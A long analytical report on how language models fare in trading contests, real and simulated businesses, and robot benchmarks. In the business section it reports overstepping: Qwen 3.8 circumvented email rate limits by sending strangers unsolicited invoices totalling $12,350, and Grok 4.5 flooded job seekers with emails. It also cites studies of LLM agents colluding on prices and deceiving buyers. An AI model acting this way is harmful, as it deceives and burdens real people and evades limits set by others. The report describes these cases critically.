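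A week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had each roughly doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency, and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If a single random trader has a 10% chance of doing that well, at least one of six independent random traders would do so 47% of the time. The models' final results also looked no better than random. Ross rightly concluded that the contest provided very little evidence of skill, but it also provided little evidence against skill, because a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 could easily have looked random over 17 days.

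Nof1 held a follow-up, season 1.5, in November and December 2025. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest. They traded tokens that tracked the share prices of US technology companies, according to 金科之家网. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its value. Grok 4.20 gained almost 35% with 158 trades in the version whose prompt showed models how their rivals were doing. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt, although it had won the first season with only 43. It may have traded less in the first season because of the prompt or the market. Nof1 had not started season 2 by late November 2026.

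In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong began a longer trial in which ten models traded mainly currencies. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports six-week returns ranging from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. In one passage, however, Kimi K2.5 is described as having the strongest return, which contradicts the rest of the announcement. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen made between 500 and 800. The school says that the trading was live and that each model started with $100,000, but it doesn't say whether the money was real.

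Two other contests used real prices and imaginary money. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models divided portfolios among US stocks and among contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Models that people rated highly in conversation didn't necessarily trade well. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, where agents decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold a single stock or cryptocurrency.

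One of its agents, running on GPT-4.1, earned 40.83% on Tesla stock in two months with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which the formula converts to a $t$ of about 2.6. Buying Tesla at the start and keeping it would have earned 46.88%, with a ratio of 6.00 and a $t$ of about 2.4, so the agent's high $t$ mainly reflects the rise in Tesla's price rather than skill. A test of skill has to use the difference between the agent's returns and the stock's. The agent earned less, although its returns were slightly smoother. The published formula for returns also omits fees.

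| Contest | Prices | Money | Length | Expected $t$ for a Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Real | Real | 17 days | 0.2 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Real | Real | About 2 weeks | 0.2 |
| University of Hong Kong | Real | Not specified | 6 weeks | 0.3 |
| LiveTradeBench | Real | Simulated | 50 days | 0.4 |
| Agent Market Arena | Real | Simulated | 2 months | 0.4 |

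The contests are somewhat more informative together than individually. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 and found that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. One would expect this from traders who have little or no skill and pay fees. However, the contests overlap in time and markets, so they aren't 11 independent tests.

Public contests may also understate what models can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a hedge fund, with its private research and better access to markets. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, expects people whose agents start making money to keep quiet about it, which would leave mostly unprofitable agents in public contests.

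A narrower task could show skill sooner. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks models to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. With 100 independent predictions, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so 68% would clearly beat a coin toss. But that may be the wrong comparison if most companies' results go the same way, and a correct prediction earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

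### Backtests that contain the future

A backtest applies a strategy to past prices to see how it would have performed. It can cover decades in an afternoon, which would solve the problem of short contests. It works reasonably well for a fixed rule such as "buy when the price hits a one-month low", provided nobody tries many rules and reports only the best one.

Testing a language model on past markets can introduce look-ahead bias, because its training text may describe what happened next. Suppose someone asks a model trained in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model has learned from many accounts of that month's crash and the later recovery, which make "buy" a more probable continuation even if it can't recall a single price. Telling it to ignore everything after March 2020 doesn't remove that information from its weights.

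The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future into a test. Testing only companies that are large and well known today leaves out those that went bankrupt. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a study called FINSABER that avoided this by including companies that later failed. Earlier studies had tested three to eight stocks over a few months. When FINSABER used more than 100 stocks over 20 years, most of the models' reported advantages disappeared. The models took too little risk when the market was rising and too much when it was falling.

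A team at Tsinghua University tried to keep the long test period while hiding the information that models could remember. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models traded Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, without seeing any details that identified the companies. The researchers then split each stock's daily return into parts:

$$r_{i,t}=f_{0,t}+\sum_k x_{i,k,t-1}\lambda_{k,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

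The first term, $f_{0,t}$, is the return that all the stocks shared on day $t$. Each $x_{i,k,t-1}$ measures how strongly stock $i$ had some characteristic the day before, such as high volatility, and $\lambda_{k,t}$ is the return associated with that characteristic. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, is the part of the return specific to the stock. If a stock rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, and stocks as volatile as this one typically gain another 1.5%, the remainder is 0.5%. The sum of the remainders across an agent's holdings estimates how well it picks stocks.

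Klement (2026) summarises results for ten models in *AI cannot pick stocks*. Five beat the main Chinese index, which returned 36.9%, and Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%. But stock picking itself added only 0.2% to Claude Opus 4.7's return and reduced the returns of the other nine models. Qwen's large gain therefore came from the market's rise and the kinds of stock it held.

A model might still recognise a famous company from its price movements, or remember when the Chinese market rose. Such leaks would normally improve the results, so they can't explain the poor stock picking. But hiding the names could have made the task harder by removing knowledge that a real investor is allowed to use. The method also counts a well-timed move into volatile stocks as style, so it can't rule out skill at choosing styles. Even so, the study shows that a high return can be misleading. *LLM Trading Agents Earn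 Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) and *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) appear from their titles to reach similar conclusions. Beta is the return from moving with the market, and alpha is the return beyond that.

The only way to fully rule out look-ahead bias is to test a model on dates after its training ended. In DeepFund, one such test, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the US market fell 6.9%. But such a test can't cover more time than has passed since training ended, so researchers have to choose between a clean test that is too short and a longer one that may include data the model was trained on.

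### How markets react to a model

Backtests, and contests with simulated money, treat prices as if the model's trades had no effect on them. Yu and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for a small portfolio of heavily traded stocks. Large orders do move prices, and in many markets the change roughly follows a square-root rule:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P}\approx\sigma_d\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

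Here $\sigma_d$ is the asset's daily volatility, $Q$ is the size of the order and $V$ is the market's daily trading volume. If the volatility is 2% and the order is 1% of daily volume, the price moves by about $0.02\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.002$, or 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%. Claude's $67,000 bitcoin trade would move a market with $10 billion of daily volume and the same volatility by about 0.005%.

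Large trades move prices, which limits what small contests can show about large investments. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.3% per trade might do well with $10,000, but a fund using it to trade 4% of the daily volume could lose the whole gain by pushing up the price as it bought. Faulty software can also move prices unintentionally, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

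Forecasts can change prices too. If a model predicts that silver will rise tomorrow and enough people believe it, they buy today, and the price rises today instead. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this kind of feedback, where a forecast affects the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Suppose a signal normally precedes a 1% rise the next day. People who see the forecast buy at once, which uses up half of the predicted rise, so a forecast of $f$ percent leaves a rise of $1-0.5f$ percent for the next day. A model trained on old records predicts 1%, but the price rises only 0.5%. After retraining on the new data, it predicts 0.5%, fewer people buy in advance, and the price rises 0.75%. With repeated retraining, its forecasts go from 1% to 0.5%, 0.75% and 0.625%, and settle at two thirds of a percent, where the forecast matches the outcome.

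With a stronger reaction, such as $1-1.5f$, the forecasts go from 1 to −0.5, then 1.75, then −1.625, and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to the model. They also show that the forecast it settles on may not be the best available, because each retraining fits the reaction to the previous model and doesn't account for the reaction to the new one.

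Stock markets show signs of such a reaction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which language models' ratings of news headlines predicted the next day's returns, but the predictions became less useful as more people used language models. This may be because traders were acting on the same headlines sooner, although markets could have started reacting to news faster for other reasons.

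If many traders use similar models, they might also all buy or sell at once. The contests provide some evidence against this, at least when the models differ. In Alpha Arena, where every model had identical instructions, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), language models repeated a laboratory trading experiment and followed the crowd less than people had. Neither result covers thousands of accounts that use the same model, prompt and news feed, which would be more likely to act alike.

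The evidence for collusion is stronger. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices well above the competitive level without instructions to cooperate. Small changes in the prompt affected how high the prices went. Real markets have more sellers and more disruption, so high prices might be harder to maintain there.

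### Simulated and real shops

A model running a business has to deal with customers and suppliers as well as prices. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates this with a vending machine in San Francisco. A model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some simulated suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers ask for refunds. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather and season.

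In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. Each average comes from five simulated years, and a real shop could not repeat a year in this way. The best models worked steadily all year and got good prices from suppliers.

Andon Labs later tried something similar with real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), and published the results on December 5, 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and had to offer something people couldn't get by asking a chatbot and deliver it within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all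 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. According to Andon Labs, it had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Even so, a business that spent nothing would have ranked above all 15.

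Revenue can be misleading. Claude's shop for same-day funeral programmes had the highest revenue of any of Claude's businesses, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, $503.

Bottleneck Labs ran two trials with fewer restrictions. In one, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. Websites' bot checks stopped it from posting advertisements, so it paid $99.50 for 50 testers, mainly to increase the app's user count, and encouraged them to buy it. The model changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

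In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. When email providers limited how much Qwen 3.8 could send, it used a payment service to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales technique. Grok 4.5 sent so many emails to job seekers that one of them started a public discussion about it. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents.

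The providers' limits and the complaints were also feedback, and they came much sooner than any profit could have. The agents treated the limits as obstacles to get around. El and Zou found that deception rose when models competed for simulated buyers, but the people who received Qwen's invoices were real and hadn't agreed to take part.

### Why the real businesses failed

Customers came to the simulated vending machine whether or not the model did anything to attract them. The real businesses started without customers, because a new website has no visitors until its owner finds some. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through paid advertisements on Google.

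In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, the seven businesses together had only 11 genuine visitors. Faisal says that people running such businesses typically turn about 4% of advertisement clicks into sales. At that rate, 11 visitors would produce no sales 64% of the time. The lack of revenue is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents could run a shop that had customers, though the low number of visitors shows that they were bad at finding customers.

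In MMM-Bench, Claude made 11 sales and turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, which implies about 650 clicks. At the human average of 4% and the same average price, it would have made about 26 sales, worth $1,640. That would have reduced its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. So Claude's websites or products were probably part of the problem. With only 11 sales, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3%, which is still below 4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human average may include established businesses with reviews and returning customers.

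The short deadline made the losses worse. A business pays for its website and first advertisements immediately, but a customer may take a week to decide, and the owner needs time to find out which advertisements work. A year of simulated trading gives a model time to recover these early costs. But more time helps only if the business eventually makes money on each sale, and 77 hours is too short to show whether any of the 15 businesses would have.

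Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, helps separate these explanations. The shop had customers nearby and ran for much longer than 77 hours. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed it for about a month in the first phase, in spring 2025, and lost money. It sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. These were failures of skill, since the customers were willing to pay more.

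In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Because the models, tools and rules all changed, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Still, it suggests that a model can run a small shop reasonably well if people already want to buy from it.

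A real café provides a little more support because, unlike the websites, it could attract people passing on the street. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Mona a lease, a budget and control of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade in the first two weeks. That doesn't show the café made a profit, and some customers may have come out of curiosity about a café run by AI.

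The vending simulator probably measures real skills, such as negotiating with suppliers and keeping track of stock over thousands of messages. High scores on it are a poor guide to results on MMM-Bench, mainly because it doesn't test finding something that strangers want and persuading them to buy it. Testing that would require simulating strangers realistically. Andon Labs could learn more by keeping the 15 real businesses open for a year, with enough money to keep advertising. However, each model would get only five attempts, all in the same economy.

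## Sensors and robots: partial views and moving bodies

A model that watches a building, works in a laboratory or controls a robot relies on sensors, which give partial and sometimes wrong information. The thermometer in a shop's freezer, for example, is less exact than the shop's bank balance. Robots add another difficulty, because each movement changes both the world and the robot's view of it.

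### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a freezer is faulty 2% of the time, and its alarm is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. If the alarm goes off, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}\approx0.28$$

Most alarms are false because working freezers are much more common than faulty ones. In 10,000 checks, the freezer is faulty 200 times, and the alarm goes off in 190 of those checks. It also goes off in 490 of the 9,800 checks when the freezer is working, so only 190 of the 680 alarms are real.

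A second alarm raises the probability of a fault from 28% to about 88%. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by $0.95/0.05=19$, so two alarms take the odds from 1:49 to 19:49 and then to 361:49. This assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. If both are next to the door and someone leaves it open for a minute, both may give a false alarm. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 28% after the second alarm.

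A harness might pass the alarm to a model as the words "freezer fault detected", which look like a statement of fact. Weighing the alarm properly also requires the sensor's error rate, how common faults are, and the cost of each mistake. If sending someone to look costs $20 and losing the stock costs $500, a 28% chance of a fault means an expected loss of $140. A single alarm therefore justifies the visit, but not throwing the stock away.

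### Calibration and drift

Many sensors roughly follow the equation

$$y=a+bx+\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the true value, $y$ is the reading and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A perfectly adjusted thermometer has $a=0$ and $b=1$. Calibration means estimating $a$ and $b$ by measuring things whose values are already known. If a thermometer averages 1.5°C in melting ice, which is at 0°C, then $a$ is 1.5. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the typical random error to a tenth but leaves the 1.5 degrees untouched. A model that responds to doubt by taking more readings from the same thermometer will get a more precise wrong answer.

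Drift is a gradual change in $a$ or $b$. If a freezer's reading rises by half a degree a month, the freezer may be warming up or the sensor may be ageing. Nobody can tell which from the readings alone, so someone has to check the sensor against ice again.

Cameras need calibration too, because a robot has to convert a position in an image into a position on the table. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026), a software developer with no background in robotics, describes doing this at home. Bercik bought an assembled robot arm for $415 and a webcam for $50, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the control software. They began with very small movements and printed AprilTags, square codes that a program can easily find in an image. They intended to put a sheet of tags on the table and more on the arm's joints, work out the geometry from the images, and then plan a grasp. Much of the early work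 went into software that cut the power when a motor was overloaded.

### Reading an instrument

A model in a laboratory has to choose measurements as well as interpret them. 机器之心's *逼近GPT-6 Astra！韩松团队让Qwen3.8-27B在5090上操作机械臂，现已开源* (2026) describes a demonstration of PEAR, an MIT project that connected a small open model to a two-armed robot. The robot had bottles of iodine solution, phenolphthalein and ethanol in front of it, and the researchers asked the model how to check whether a liquid was alkaline. The model chose the phenolphthalein and dripped some into the liquid, which turned pink.

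The pink colour was good evidence that the liquid was alkaline. A colourless result would have been weaker evidence that it wasn't, because phenolphthalein turns pink only above a pH of about 8, and a weakly alkaline liquid can have a lower pH. The demonstration shows that a model can connect a question, a reagent and a movement. Running a laboratory would also require it to notice when a reagent is old or a sample is contaminated, even though nothing looks wrong.

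Models still misread much scientific evidence even when they don't have to physically handle anything. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models attempted 161 tasks involving scientific images, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Zooming in can reveal a missed detail, but it doesn't provide a new measurement. If a model misunderstands what the image shows, it may make the same mistake at every magnification.

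### Losing track of the robot

Hidden state is anything that affects what happens next but doesn't appear in the current reading. For example, a freezer's motor can be close to failing while the temperature reading is still normal. For a robot, hidden state often includes its own location, because its camera shows a corridor and not coordinates.

One way to handle this is to keep a probability for every possible state, called a belief, and update it after each action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$:

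$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the robot, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to locations that fit the new camera image. The freezer calculation is the same update with two states and no movement. Without new observations, small errors build up. A robot that sets off two degrees in the wrong direction is about 35 centimetres off course after 10 metres, and any error in its next turn makes this worse.

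Language models don't normally calculate such beliefs. They have to infer the location from the earlier images and commands in their prompt. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 11 navigation tasks in a simulator. The model told a four-legged robot how fast to walk and turn, while separate software moved the legs. In one task, the robot had to return to its starting point after all the landmarks had disappeared. In another, the researchers secretly corrupted the model's commands, so it had to notice that the robot was drifting off course.

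The models could complete simple routes but failed at tasks that required keeping track of location for long. Adding a compass reading, the robot's direction in degrees, improved results in every configuration tested. But adding depth information to the camera image had little effect and slightly hurt the stronger models' results.

The same problems appeared on a real robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors with any harness the researchers tried. Some missed an opening as they passed it, and others mistakenly concluded that they had turned into a corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target, a table marked with a blue X, reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a cross drawn at the centre of its camera view to help it aim. It recognised a small bin, reasoned that the bin was out of the way because it was to the left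 of the cross, and walked the robot into it.

Grok correctly identified the table in the image and Claude correctly identified the bin, but each was wrong about where the object was relative to the robot, which shows why recognising an object isn't enough. These were individual runs, so they don't give failure rates.

### Three ways to move a robot

A developer can connect a model to a robot's motors in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the movement the model controls.

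With a skill library, the model chooses from actions that other software can already perform. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this approach to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Given a spill to clean up, the language model produced steps such as "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill". It used general knowledge to rule out bad ideas, such as using a placemat as a rag, but did not control how the gripper picked up the rag.

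Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a much more capable model a similar library in *HomeBody*. GPT-6 Astra controls a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by calling skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system stores images from places the robot has been, so the model can find things that are out of view. In a kitchen it hadn't been trained on, the system gathered bags of coffee and threw out spoiled milk and juice cartons. When someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was, the model used the stored images to find it. After each skill, the harness reports whether it worked, so the model can change its plan. The design makes long tasks easier, but the model can't do anything it doesn't have a suitable skill for.

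A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Understanding AI describes Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, as the turning point for this approach. Its versions had billions of parameters, compared with 35 million for the earlier RT-1. According to Williams, Google took a model that could already interpret images and text and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model learned to output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation, but its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

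According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7*, developers of VLAs are betting that a good model and a lot of data will work for movement as they did for text. Later VLAs include π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which controls robots ranging from pairs of arms to full humanoids. Google DeepMind uses it with a separate planning model, so some of these systems still separate planning from movement.

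The remaining approach uses a general-purpose model with no separate VLA. The model can write a control program that reads the sensors and commands the motors on its own. It can also steer the gripper by looking at a camera image, choosing the gripper's next position, and looking again, while ordinary software calculates the joint angles for each position. The main attraction, described in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), is that developers don't have to collect demonstrations for every new task.

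Even models that are good at coding struggle to write robot control programs. The Decoder reports that in CaP-X, a test of 12 leading models by researchers from Nvidia and three universities, none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without building blocks designed by people. More attempts and more computation narrowed the gap.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several of these methods on one two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra steered from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a test that involved picking out the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When Astra instead chose predefined motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, even though that test was simpler. Steering cost about $5 per attempt. The results come from one laboratory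 setup, and Toropov works for Toloka, which sells data to AI developers. But they suggest that a skill library can limit a capable model if the library is poor or the model can't see what it is doing.

### How much control to give the model

How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as which model is used. Berman and colleagues gave models a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models specified each movement of the gripper themselves, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and many completed none. The researchers paused the simulator while the models computed each action, so slow responses don't explain the failures.

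The researchers let the models move a cursor over the gripper's camera image to get the name and distance of the object under it. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Like the compass, the cursor provided a precise measurement that the model couldn't reliably extract from the picture.

Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models did far better with the VLA than alone, but on familiar tasks they did worse than the VLA did unsupervised. They sometimes overruled movements that would have worked. The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete at all. The strongest language models made some progress on these tasks by rejecting its proposals.

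Supervision therefore helps only when the supervisor can tell whether the VLA is about to fail. A supervisor that always defers to the VLA adds nothing, and one that often intervenes can turn successes into failures. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 together completed 48% of a subset of tasks from RoboDojo, a robot benchmark.

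Home robots still often need human help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the robotics company Figure achieved 56% success on whole tasks in 30 homes its robot hadn't seen before. Figure ran the evaluation itself, though it counted every run that needed a safety intervention as a failure. The company 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by its staff for chores the robot can't do alone, so when NEO finishes a chore, a person may have been guiding it.

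### Setting up a robot dog

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first phase of a robotics experiment, which Anthropic ran in August 2025. The company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program an unfamiliar four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

Connecting to the robot and its sensors was surprisingly hard. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team with Claude finished shared tasks in about half the time, but neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

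The Claude team also made two mistakes that a software test might have missed. Using open-loop control, it told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot. The team also trained its detector to recognise a green ball, which worked until someone put the ball on green artificial grass.

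In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. The researchers ran three trials and compared Claude's average time with the human teams' times on the four tasks both teams had completed.

| | Time for the four tasks | Lines of code written in total |
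|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Claude was about 19 times as fast as the team that had used an earlier Claude model, and about 38 times as fast as the team that had used none. There was only one team of each kind, so other people might have produced quite different ratios, but the gap is too large to attribute to an unlucky choice of volunteers.

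Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and had it knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control where the ball went. To control the ball, a system has to detect that it is veering off, work out how the last push caused that, and adjust the next one. People learned to do this with a hand controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task.

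The setup tasks mostly involved getting software to work. Their results are exact or easy to check, such as whether a camera feed appears on the screen. A rolling ball, by contrast, gives continuous feedback that depends on friction, the exact point of contact and what the robot did a moment earlier. The speed-up is strong evidence that models can now quickly take control of unfamiliar hardware, but it is little evidence of how well they can handle objects with it.

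### Dishes, laundry and a toy piano

Newer models have since attempted a wider range of physical tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis began its robotics testing in October 2026 with AA-Robotics, in which models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the next test, AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

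The test has ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes, from which it can save notes and code but keeps nothing else. It then attempts ten new episodes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from the same saved files. Because the weights never change, the test measures whether a model can turn experience into notes that work in new settings.

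GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks it completed every time: the toy piano, an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor belt. In 90 episodes across the models tested, only five dishes went into the dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

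The average therefore hides a sharp divide between easy and hard tasks. Piano keys and abacus beads move in only one direction, so little can go wrong once a model has positioned the hand correctly. A dish can tilt or slip as the hand releases it. Clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them, and part of each garment is always out of sight, so the 61% average is no guide to how well the robot would handle laundry.

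Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into the Robot Intelligence Index. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in such rankings. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

The index uses a rating $R$ like those in chess. The odds that system A outscores system B on the same benchmark are

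$$\text{odds}=10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051, compared with about 1,250 for π0, the best system in October 2024. The difference of about 800 points implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in Astra's favor, but not that Astra is 100 times as capable. A system that completes 12% of the tasks on a long benchmark will outscore one that completes 10% almost every time, even though both fail most of the tasks.

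The absolute results are more modest. On the real robots of a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC, the best general model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Those figures appear to include the failed attempts, because Playground projects that a model with nine successes in ten would need about 3 minutes and $12 per task "purely by failing less". If so, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50, and the high cost per completed task is mostly due to low reliability.

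Playground projects such a model within a year if progress continues at the pace set since September. If progress follows the slower two-year trend, a model would complete only about a quarter of the hardest tasks by then. Three months is a short time for judging which projection is more likely, especially since two models released eight days apart account for most of the recent jump.

### Contact and force

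Roboticists' doubts about general models concern mostly what happens when a robot touches something. Suppose a gripper is lowering a puzzle piece into a hole and is two millimetres off. In the air, this error has no effect. When the piece hits the edge of the hole, the force depends on how stiff the arm is. In a simple model,

$$F=k\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the distance the arm tries to push past the surface and $k$ is its stiffness. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, two millimetres produce 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram object. The piece may jam, or slip in the gripper. The camera can't show the force, and the gripper often blocks its view of the hole at the moment when the view matters most.

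In an early test reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Placing the block in the bowl allows an error of several centimetres and needs no careful pushing. The samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Force sensors would fill in some of the missing information, but they may not be enough. Berman and colleagues gave their models readings from the gripper's force sensors after every movement, and the models still rarely completed a task by direct control. Because each reading arrived only after the movement had finished, the models couldn't ease off and wiggle a piece almost as soon as it caught, as a person would.

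新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar pattern on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. Four general models did better than dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the dedicated model Paimon at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it badly. When the prompt included a hint about how to grip the pot, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. The model could use the information about the handles but hadn't applied it without the hint.

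Performance on the same benchmark depended on what information the harness returned. When the harness did not report the difference between the intended and actual movement, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 to 58 minutes. When the researchers removed the record of earlier steps, the system placed a block in a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, the robot picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

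Berman and colleagues found that removing most of a long history usually made little difference, but they kept the first ten turns and the most recent ones. The two results are consistent if a model mainly needs to remember what it has just tried. They also suggest that some apparent failures of physical skill come from the harness, where they are much easier to fix.

The evidence on physical contact is also changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra seated the part correctly in all ten conveyor episodes, though in simulation, which only approximates real contact. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on these tasks rose 21-fold. The objection remains, as the dishes and laundry show, but these results weaken the claim that language models can't learn precise physical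 work.

### Transfer or training for robots

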